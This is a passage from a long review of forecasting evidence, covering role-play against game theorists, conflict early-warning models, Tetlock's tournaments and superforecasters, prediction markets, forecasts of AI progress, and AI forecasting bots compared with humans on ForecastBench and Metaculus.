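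Jonathan Slapin argued in 2014 that procedural models may have predicted poorly because of measurement error, so the theory behind them could still be right. In *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) accept that measurement error matters but dispute several of Slapin's assumptions, and conclude that bargaining models do predict better than procedural ones. The dispute matters little to a forecaster, because a correct theory can still predict badly from poor data, as Markowitz's did.

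Procedural models can predict more accurately if analysts estimate the payoffs correctly. *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms* studied negotiations between 1997 and 2013 in which failure to agree would have been very damaging. The compromise model was again accurate, but so was a procedural model that included this damage. Earlier procedural models may have done badly partly because their estimates of it were wrong. The improved model was still more sensitive to measurement error than the compromise model.

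### Game theorists against students playing roles

In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its electricity generator. To predict how the new competitors would behave, executives at a rival company, Contact Energy, role-played the companies' managers. They ignored the result because it was so unlike what they expected, but it matched what later happened. They also tried game theory, which a manager later described as "no help at all".

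In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) tells this story and then tests whether it generalises. Green took real conflicts, changed the names, and gave people a short description and a list of possible decisions. Some students chose the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists did the same, with as much time as they liked. Other students each received one role and negotiated with the other parties for up to about an hour. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

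Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, combines the results for eight conflicts. The figures are percentages of correct forecasts:

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
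| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The game theorists did no better than students guessing, and barely better than chance. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and the more experienced ones were right 29% of the time. The most common role-play result matched the real decision in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer matched it in three.

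Game theorists did better in the earlier study, where 37% of their forecasts were right, against 28% for unaided judgement. Their lead came from a sixth case, in which they were right 84% of the time. In that case, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, and nobody represented the consumers. Green left it out of the later comparison because the parties never interacted. It is only one case, but it suggests that game theorists may predict a self-interested decision well but struggle when several sides respond to each other.

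People often try to predict an opponent's decisions by imagining themselves in the opponent's place, but Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, found that this was little better than chance. Across nine conflicts, students who thought about the roles were right 33% of the time and postgraduates at a naval school 31%, compared with 28% for chance. Groups who acted out the roles reached 60%. A person working alone has to invent every side's reactions, including reactions to reactions. In a group, each person plays one role and reacts to what the others actually do, so nobody needs a theory of the conflict.

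The results call for caution because eight conflicts is a small sample. Hundreds of people took part, but everyone who forecast the same conflict read the same description. Role-play did beat the game theorists in all eight, which would happen by luck only once in 256 times if the methods were equally good. Green also can't show that these conflicts are typical. When critics suggested that they were unsuitable for game theory, Green added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had written about. The game theorists' score rose to 39% on those, but role-play scored 63%.

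A more serious objection is that the experiments tested game theorists rather than game theory, since there is no evidence that any of the participants built a formal model. In the first study they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and only 21 of the 558 people contacted sent in answers. Six of those who declined said game theory wasn't appropriate for such problems. Bueno de Mesquita's method, by contrast, starts with detailed information from specialists. So the two lines of research don't contradict each other, and neither includes a comparison of a properly built model with role-play on the same conflicts.

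Finally, for six of the eight conflicts, researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the real one was known. In a live dispute, someone has to think of the right option before a forecaster can choose it, so all the accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic. There is no obvious reason why this would favour role-play, though.

### Forecasting wars

Role-play and bargaining models need a known dispute with known parties, while statistical forecasters monitor many countries at once and estimate where violence will start, continue or get worse. ViEWS, an early-warning project at Uppsala University and PRIO, has organised public forecasting challenges. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. In the second, they gave a probability for each possible number of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June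 2025.

The second format suits the subject better because it gives the full set of probabilities, and a single number can't describe the risk. Suppose a peaceful country has a 98% chance of no deaths next month and a 2% chance of a war that kills 1,000 people. The most likely number of deaths is 0, which leaves out the possible war, and the average is 20, which almost certainly won't happen.

"No change" is a hard baseline to beat in forecasting war because most countries at peace stay at peace and most wars go on. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 are at war. Over the next year, two of those wars end and two of the 80 peaceful countries go to war. A forecaster who predicts no change is right about 96 countries and has a Brier score of 0.04, but misses every outbreak. A forecaster who uses the base rates, a 90% chance that a war continues and a 2.5% chance that one starts, scores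 0.0375, which is slightly better.

Suppose a better model identifies ten peaceful countries with a 10% risk of war, seven times the risk in the other 70. That would be a considerable achievement, but it would improve the score only to 0.0369.

The outbreak of a war is also harder to predict than its continuation because forecasters have less evidence. When a country is already at war, recent figures for deaths and fighting are a good guide to the next month. A country that has been peaceful for decades has a record full of zeros, but so do dozens of others that will stay peaceful, so the record doesn't help forecasters tell them apart. They have to rely on weaker signs, such as political tension or bad economic news, and there are few past outbreaks to show how much each sign matters.

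Conflict Forecast's *The Project* describes a system that focuses on these harder cases, because prevention could still work there. The system generates risk scores automatically, and the research team does not adjust them. The team expects this to cause some errors that a country expert would avoid, but leaving the scores unadjusted makes them comparable between countries.

Experts also struggle to predict sudden changes. *Limits of Prediction*, a 2019 article in the CIA's journal, says that when events break from the norm, "even the most seasoned analyst regresses to throwing darts". This is an insider's opinion, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of rare events. Prediction markets don't remove the difficulty. *Revenge of the Experts*, from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, argues that money at stake makes forecasts more useful only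 if traders start from good information, above all a sound base rate.

A modest gain in accuracy can still be useful. In the imaginary world of 100 countries, a foreign ministry with the better model could watch ten peaceful countries instead of 80 and expect to catch half of the new wars. The model would help the ministry decide where to send diplomats, but nine of the ten warnings would be false alarms, so it would be a poor basis for drastic action.

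## Evidence from human forecasting tournaments

A foreign ministry that wants to know where a war might start is more likely to ask an expert than to consult a statistical model. Until the 1980s, hardly anyone had checked how often such experts were right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and began collecting their predictions to see which came true (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

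### Experts against simple extrapolation

Tetlock published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. The participants were 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003 they had made about 27,000 forecasts. Most questions had three possible answers, and the experts gave each one a probability. For example, a country's defence spending could stay within its recent range, rise above it or fall below it.

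Someone who knows nothing can assign each of three possible answers a probability of one third. The experts were worse calibrated than that, though somewhat better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about 25% of the time. Harford repeats the popular summary that the experts barely beat dart-throwing chimps.

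Tetlock compared the experts not only with random guessing but also with simple formulas, such as one that assumes the recent rate of change will continue. The experts did not clearly beat these formulas in any field. The best experts' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while more elaborate statistical models explained 47%. The questions suited the formulas because many were about quantities like spending and growth, which governments measure regularly and which rarely change suddenly.

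Specialist knowledge didn't help much either. The experts predicted about as well outside their specialty as inside it, though they beat Berkeley students who had read only a short briefing. Knowing a moderate amount about a country seems to have been enough to predict about as well as a specialist.

How the experts reasoned mattered more. Tetlock gave them a questionnaire about their style of thinking and described two styles using names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big theory, such as realism about great powers or faith in free markets. "Foxes" combine many smaller ideas and are quicker to admit exceptions. Foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Hedgehogs making long-range predictions within their own specialty did worst, perhaps because knowing more facts helped them find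 more support for a favourite theory.

The hedgehogs come closest to reasoning from first principles, and their worse forecasts are the best-known evidence against doing so in politics. But this is evidence against relying on a single model more than against using models at all. A fox who settles somewhere between five rough theories gets some of the benefit of averaging five analysts, because the theories' errors partly cancel. Even the foxes were less accurate than the extrapolation formulas. The comparison of foxes and hedgehogs also wasn't an experiment, and in Tetlock's next project, scores on a similar questionnaire were only very weakly related to accuracy.

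### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year tournament. Five university teams recruited volunteers and sent in daily probabilities for 100 to 150 geopolitical questions a year, such as whether a certain leader would lose office by a given date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project.

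In the first year of the tournament, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability, training in scenario thinking, or no training. They also randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to discuss the questions in a team. The probability training taught people to look for base rates, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases.

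| Comparison | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Training of under an hour, against none | 6% to 11% |
| Average team member, against people working alone, first year | 23% |
| Superforecasters in elite teams, against their own previous year | about 50% |

The training figure comes from Welton Chang and colleagues, who checked all four years, and the other two come from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). Even a 6% improvement is remarkable for an hour's work. Teams helped less than the table suggests if the aim is one good forecast rather than good individual forecasters. An ordinary team's pooled forecast beat that of people working separately by only about 10%, because pooling alone provides much of the benefit of sharing information.

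Only the first two rows come from random assignment. After each year, the researchers took the most accurate 2% of forecasters, about 60 people after the first year, called them superforecasters and put them in teams of about a dozen. These people pulled further ahead in the second year, when they should have fallen back toward the average if their first-year results had been luck. About 70% of superforecasters kept that rank from one year to the next, and forecasters' scores in successive years had a correlation of about 0.65. These results rule out luck as the main explanation, but they don't separate talent from the effect of sharing a team with other keen and able people.

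The project also had a formula for pooling forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average away from 50%. One such formula turns an average of p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. Suppose ten people each hold a different clue that a government will fall, and each says 70% on the strength of that one clue. Somebody who had all ten clues would be much surer than 70%, and the formula imitates that person. If all ten had read the same article, there would be only one clue, and the formula would make the forecast overconfident. For this reason it helped teams, who had already shared their clues, less than it helped people working separately.

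The project beat the average forecast of IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other university teams. The evidence is weaker for the widely repeated claim that superforecasters also beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin traced that claim in 2022 and found that it was based on comparing the project's best formula for pooling forecasts with a prediction market among analysts, so much of the gap may come from the pooling.

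### What the better forecasters did

In a 2015 paper, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues looked for what accurate forecasters had in common. They studied 743 people who had made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years. These are some of the correlations with accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

| Trait or habit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
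| How often the person updated each forecast | 0.49 |
| Fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar visual puzzles) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge | about 0.2 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that a trait explains by itself, so fluid intelligence explains about 5% of the differences in accuracy and updating about 24%. Intelligence may matter more among the general public than among these volunteers, who were already well above average, because a trait that varies little within a group can't explain much of the variation in that group. Regular forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and knowledge than about 70% of the public, and superforecasters higher than about 80%. Most of the difference in scores is therefore between the public and the people who sign up for a forecasting tournament.

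The figure for updating probably also overstates the effect of reasoning, because frequent updating reflects having the time as well as skill. The project scored people on every day a question was open, so someone who changed a forecast the morning after an election earned a better score than someone who changed it a month later.

Ville Satopää and colleagues took a different approach in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021). They asked what kind of error the better forecasters avoided, and divided it into three kinds:

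- Bias: the forecasts are too high or too low on average.
- Lack of information: the forecasts don't move with the facts that decide the outcome.
- Noise: the forecasts move for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as mood or the order in which someone read the news.

Noise here means scatter in people's judgement, which can in principle be removed, unlike the irreducible uncertainty that is also called noise in the bias-variance formula. By one estimate, roughly half of the gain in accuracy came from less noise, and roughly a quarter each from less bias and more information. Noise reduction also contributed a lot to the gains from training and from working in teams. The split depends on a statistical model of how people form probabilities, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

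Scatter in forecasts reduces accuracy more than one might think. Suppose the right probability for a set of events is 70%. Someone who always forecasts 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21. Someone who forecasts 50% half the time and 90% the other half is also right on average, but each forecast is off by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the score. The resulting 0.25 is no better than the score from always answering 50%.

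So a large part of superforecasters' advantage came from applying their knowledge more consistently, which is also why Dawes's formulas beat the experts they imitated. Better theories of world politics can only have contributed through the share of the advantage that came from information, which also includes the benefit of reading more news.

### A forecast from a base rate

Here is how a skilled forecaster might work on a question, with invented numbers. Will a certain prime minister leave office within six months?

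1. Find a base rate. Say 25% of prime ministers in similar countries leave office in any given year.
2. Adjust it to the horizon. If they leave at a steady rate, 75% survive a year and √0.75, or 87%, survive six months. The starting forecast is 13%, which is odds of about 0.15 to 1.
3. Adjust for the case. A small party has just quit the coalition. If that is three times as common before a departure as at other times, the odds triple to 0.46, and the forecast rises to 32%.
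4. Look for something on the other side. The ruling party has no obvious successor, and suppose that this is half as common before a departure. The odds halve to 0.23, which gives 19%.
5. Keep updating. If two months pass without news, only four months of risk remain, and the forecast should drift down to about 13%.

Each step is a heuristic. The forecaster ignores most facts about the country, uses round multipliers, and treats the two clues as unrelated, though they may well overlap. A hedgehog would instead start with a theory of why coalitions collapse, and might arrive at 80% without asking how often prime ministers leave.

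Steps 3 and 4 still require causal reasoning. No table shows how much more often a coalition partner quits before a prime minister leaves office, so someone has to think about why the partner left and whether the government can still pass a budget. Starting from the base rate limits the damage if that thinking is wrong. If the party's departure has no effect, the forecast should have been 7% instead of 19%, and the error adds only 0.014 to the expected score. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, the base rate no longer matters if the prime minister announces a resignation for next week.

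### Longer horizons

Most questions in the Good Judgment Project closed within a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, which included longer-range questions, the experts' accuracy fell toward chance at about five years. Nobody has shown that superforecasters do much better at that range, because the tournaments haven't run long enough.

Researchers can check old predictions instead of waiting years for new ones to come due. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined forecasting exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge.

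A 2023 paper by Tetlock and colleagues compares specialists with generalists at horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years, using a rare set of precise forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons that experts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. As the horizon lengthened, accuracy also fell faster for border changes than for nuclear weapons. A plausible reason is that a nuclear programme takes decades and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise, while a border may move because a state suddenly collapses, as the Soviet Union did.

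Long-range forecasts are most likely to succeed on slow-moving subjects like these, but errors still accumulate even if nothing about the world is chaotic. Suppose 1% of borders change each year and a forecaster believes it is 2%. The forecast for next year is off by one point, which hardly affects the score. Over 25 years, the true chance that a given border changes at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, but the forecaster says 1 − 0.98²⁵, or 40%, an error of 18 points. Few people can tell a 1% annual risk from a 2% one by intuition or from a few decades of data.

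Governments and companies that plan for the distant future often use foresight exercises instead, in which people work through several imagined scenarios. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, which summarises a review of the research, found robust evidence that human forecasting and statistical prediction are useful but little evidence that foresight exercises work, partly because people in that field have shown little interest in checking. Harford defends the exercises by arguing that they make experts and decision makers think through a problem together, which may be true but is separate from whether they predict accurately.

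### Crowds and markets

People who can't hire superforecasters can look up prediction market prices instead. The largest study of such prices so far is *The knowability of the future*, by Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, published in the journal *PNAS* in October 2026. They collected 1,014,122 forecasts from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and from Metaculus, a site where people state probabilities without betting. The questions covered ten years and twelve fields, with horizons from hours to years.

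The forecasts were very well calibrated overall, and the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that they were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a question's lifetime. They grew more accurate as the event approached, mainly because participants got better at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. A crowd that knows little a year ahead can therefore still be well calibrated by keeping its probabilities close to the base rate.

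There were exceptions in the fields where people most want forecasts. The platforms overestimated the chances of events connected with military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those connected with elections. The overestimates for military conflict would make sense if people ask about a war because it is in the news and then give too little weight to how often nothing happens.

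In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, Tabarrok (2026) writes of the markets' calibration, "Can't beat that." But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, so Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, used Brier scores to compare markets with other forecasts. Markets consistently did better in every field except sport, where the rival forecasts came from betting markets. In geopolitics they beat ViEWS, although ViEWS predicts numbers of deaths, so its output has to be converted before it can answer a market's question.

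Decker also tested whether more money makes a market more accurate. Simply comparing busy markets with quiet ones would be misleading because they differ in many other ways, so Decker used money that reached some markets more or less at random. When a trader wins an even bet on an election, the win is luck, and the trader tends to bet the winnings on other favourite subjects, such as New York's weather. This extra money had no effect on prices in the short run, and so none on accuracy. Decker thinks a larger market may still attract better forecasters over time.

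Forecasters' skill seems to matter more than the system used to combine their forecasts. Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and colleagues (2024) compared prediction markets with team forecasts, testing each with a small elite crowd and a larger ordinary one. The elite crowds were more accurate, while the two systems performed about equally well. If superforecasters' only advantage were less random error, the larger crowd should have matched them, because averaging many forecasts removes such error. It didn't, so the superforecasters must also have had less bias or more information.

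Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, says that its superforecasters still beat prediction markets. Its *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that their pooled forecast does better than the markets on central bank decisions. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts made the day before the November 2026 American midterms for 16 races. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that Mary Peltola won Alaska, which had not yet been called. If Dan Sullivan won, the scores are 0.108 and 0.130.

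Sixteen races sounds like a reasonable sample, but five of them account for the whole difference. The percentages are the chances that each source gave the Democrat, who won in every case:

| Race | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Superforecasters' gain in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
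| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

These gains add up to 0.253, and dividing by 16 gives about 0.016, slightly more than the actual lead of 0.015. The superforecasters were more optimistic about the Democrats in all five races. Senate races tend to swing together, so this looks more like one good judgement about the national mood than five separate successes. If Iowa alone had gone the other way, the lead would have shrunk to 0.004. Good Judgment also chose the comparison and did the scoring. Given their longer record, its forecasters are probably better than Polymarket's crowd, but this election adds little evidence for that.

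Statistical models did well in the same elections. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* analysis in which markets did no better for most of the race than forecasts based on polls and similar data, and moved ahead only near the end, when the polls were out of date. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that Morris's own model was better calibrated than either big market. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) tested election models by checking whether a trader who believed them would have made money. Every model lost to the market on the main contest, but some clearly beat it on less visible races, where presumably fewer traders had looked for mistakes.

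Superforecasters score 68.9 on ForecastBench, a running comparison of forecasters, and the best AI systems score 68.8. Harford explains that always saying 50% earns 50 points on this scale and perfect foresight earns 100. A forecaster who gave 68.9% to the correct outcome on every question would score 68.9. That is closer to 50 than to 100, but it corresponds to a Brier score of (1 − 0.689)², or 0.097, which is less than half the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

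How much forecasters can improve on guessing depends heavily on the subject. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares sport, where markets beat a 50% guess by only 0.04, with the mostly geopolitical questions on Metaculus, where professional forecasters beat it by 0.13. A small improvement over guessing in one field is therefore not evidence that forecasters in another have reached their limit.

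### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, as well as nearer events that could be scored sooner. When the institute scored the near-term questions in 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. On four AI milestones (three test scores and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad), superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%.

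They have gone on making the same kind of mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts were also too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too fast. Some of the misses, Todd's own among them:

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
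|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The first two forecasts in the table were bolder than those of most experts and superforecasters. The largest errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, the median guess among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September.

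Base-rate caution is the obvious possible explanation. Someone who has learned that dramatic change is rare will give most questions about such change a 5% chance, and will usually be right. The million-forecast study supports that habit even for technology, where the platforms' probabilities were too high on the whole. The 2022 tournament supports it too. Both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply too cautious about technology.

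A better explanation is that they applied the caution to the wrong quantity. "Little will change" can mean that the level stays about the same or that the growth rate does, and for AI these give very different forecasts. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the two. This was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued.

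The scale of the tests made this worse. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then fast. Suppose a model scores 5% on a new test and its odds of solving a problem multiply by five each year. The scores after one, two and three years are 21%, 57% and 87%. A forecaster who sees the rise from 5% to 21% and adds 16 points a year expects 37% and 53% for the second and third years. Todd admits to a version of this error. He overlooked that a jump from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A better heuristic, drawing a straight line on the right scale, would have helped, and it would not necessarily have required a detailed theory of how AI works.

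Lack of specialist knowledge probably explains some of the rest. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave the actual AI results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, so knowing the field helped, though the guess of 2054 shows that it wasn't enough. Company leaders came closest, but part of their advantage was private information, since they see results before the public does and decide how much to spend. They also have reasons to predict fast progress whether or not it is coming, and such predictions would have made them the worst forecasters on the list in a slow period.

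It is also unclear how many separate mistakes there were. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is any anomaly. If one trend drives the results in mathematics, programming and revenue, a forecaster who misjudged that trend would get all three wrong, just as one good judgement about the Democrats improved the forecasts for five Senate races.

Forecasters who responded by raising every AI-related forecast would have made new errors. Todd underestimated progress in both mathematics and programming but may turn out to have overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they have been right.

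## Evidence from AI forecasters, 2024 to 2026

AI forecasting has improved faster than most people expected. In a February 2026 survey reported in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. By July 2026 several systems had almost matched that score, though people disagree about how much this proves.

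### How an AI forecaster works

The simplest AI forecaster is a language model that receives a question and some news articles and answers with a probability. The best systems put several models inside a program that manages the research. Take a question from a contest on Metaculus in early 2026: would OpenAI file papers for a stock-market listing before 15 March? A typical system would do the following:

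1. Split the question into smaller ones, such as how long companies usually take to file after hiring banks, and write search queries for each.
2. Search, discard pages that are out of date or irrelevant, and search again for whatever is still missing.
3. Have several models write separate analyses, each ending in a probability.
4. Take the median of these probabilities, or have another model read the analyses and choose a final one.
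5. Recalibrate the result, using the system's record on past questions.

Cassi AI, the company with the top system on ForecastBench, uses roughly this method, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Search makes AI forecasts much more accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which one system's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without it. Searching repeatedly also works better than searching once.

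The usual method for step 5 is Platt scaling, which changes the odds like this:

new odds = c × (old odds)ᵃ.

The builder chooses a and c to fit past outcomes. With c = 1, the formula is the one the Good Judgment Project used for pooled forecasts. If the system's past forecasts were too close to 50%, a will be above 1, which pushes new forecasts away from 50%. If they were overconfident, a will be below 1, and with a = 0.5 a forecast of 70% becomes 60%. Over two Metaculus contests, Platt scaling would have improved the bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016.

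Forecasting bots cost much less than human forecasters. In an autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, prize winners made about 28 calls to a language model per question, and the top 15 spent about $1.40. Alexander says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

### ForecastBench

Half of ForecastBench's questions are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates and data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and these more often concern one-off events.

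Forecasters on ForecastBench don't all answer the same questions, so the organisers adjust each Brier score for difficulty. For a market question, they subtract the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the market price was 80%, a forecaster gave 90%, and the event happened, the squared errors are 0.04 for the market and 0.01 for the forecaster. The adjusted score is then −0.03, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The organisers then convert the average adjusted score into the index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 points.

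In 2024 superforecasters came first and ordinary members of the public second, ahead of every model. By October 2025 the public had dropped to 22nd. Superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called this gap modest. A linear extrapolation suggested that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

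AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and that Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions. Cassi's overall score had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put the system at least this far behind about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support for equality. This kind of test can miss a real difference if there are too few questions.

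### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has run a more direct comparison since 2024. Ten of its professional forecasters and many bots answer the same questions over the same few months, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then compares the professionals' pooled forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it picks based on their performance on other questions.

On a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is

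100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score about −15. Zero means a tie. The last column below shows how much probability bots with that average score would typically give to an outcome that the professionals gave 70%.

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
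|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 70% |

The first four results show no improvement, and Metaculus reported a very clear win for the professionals in the fourth. The gap then almost closed. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest difference, which implies the approximate interval in the table. The summer result is closer to a tie than the spring one, but its interval is wider, so it doesn't estimate the true gap any more precisely.

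Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions in spring, but many of the bots' wins were larger. One possible reason is that the professionals were slightly bolder, which gains a little on most questions but loses a lot on the few where a confident forecast is wrong. For example, a bot that gives 1% to something that happens, when the professionals gave it 30%, scores −340 on that question. Averaged over 99 questions, that mistake lowers the bot's score by 3.4 points per question, more than the whole gap in spring. This heavy penalty may be why, among the winners of an earlier contest, bots that limited how high or low their probabilities could go tended to score better.

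The best individual humans still beat the best individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Yet the two teams were nearly level, so pooling forecasts seems to help the bots more, perhaps because their errors are more varied. However, pooling helps only if the bots are good. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals in summer.

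Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, a bot called laertes led the summer standings with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). By November, Alexander listed the Cup among the contests where AI equals or beats top humans.

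de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. Rankings in the Cup can also flatter a bot that answers everything. In summer 2025 one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551, which sounds excellent, but only 51 people had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and among them it was also 37th. That doesn't explain why a bot was in first place a year later.

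### A human score from 2024

The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench comes from 39 people who each forecast once, on 21 July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions while the human score stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its statistical method for comparing scores across the two sets of questions gets less reliable over time.

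Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked for a bias in that bridge. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so the humans might have scored better because more of their questions had prices in that range. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But the correction can't account for every difference between 2024 and 2026.

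A better reply comes from Metaculus, where humans and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In July 2026, before the spring and summer results came out, Good Judgment itself praised those contests for keeping the human benchmark up to date, and noted that the professionals had always won "by a large margin". Two quite different comparisons now suggest that the best AI systems forecast about as well as very good humans.

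The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that the institute was still gathering forecasts. Good Judgment expects the round only to replace the old human forecasts with newer ones that will also go out of date, and would prefer a contest in which humans keep updating their forecasts.

It also objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone, although they normally discuss their forecasts with each other. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that the benchmark was biased against the models, because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The top systems now pool several models, which makes that comparison fairer.

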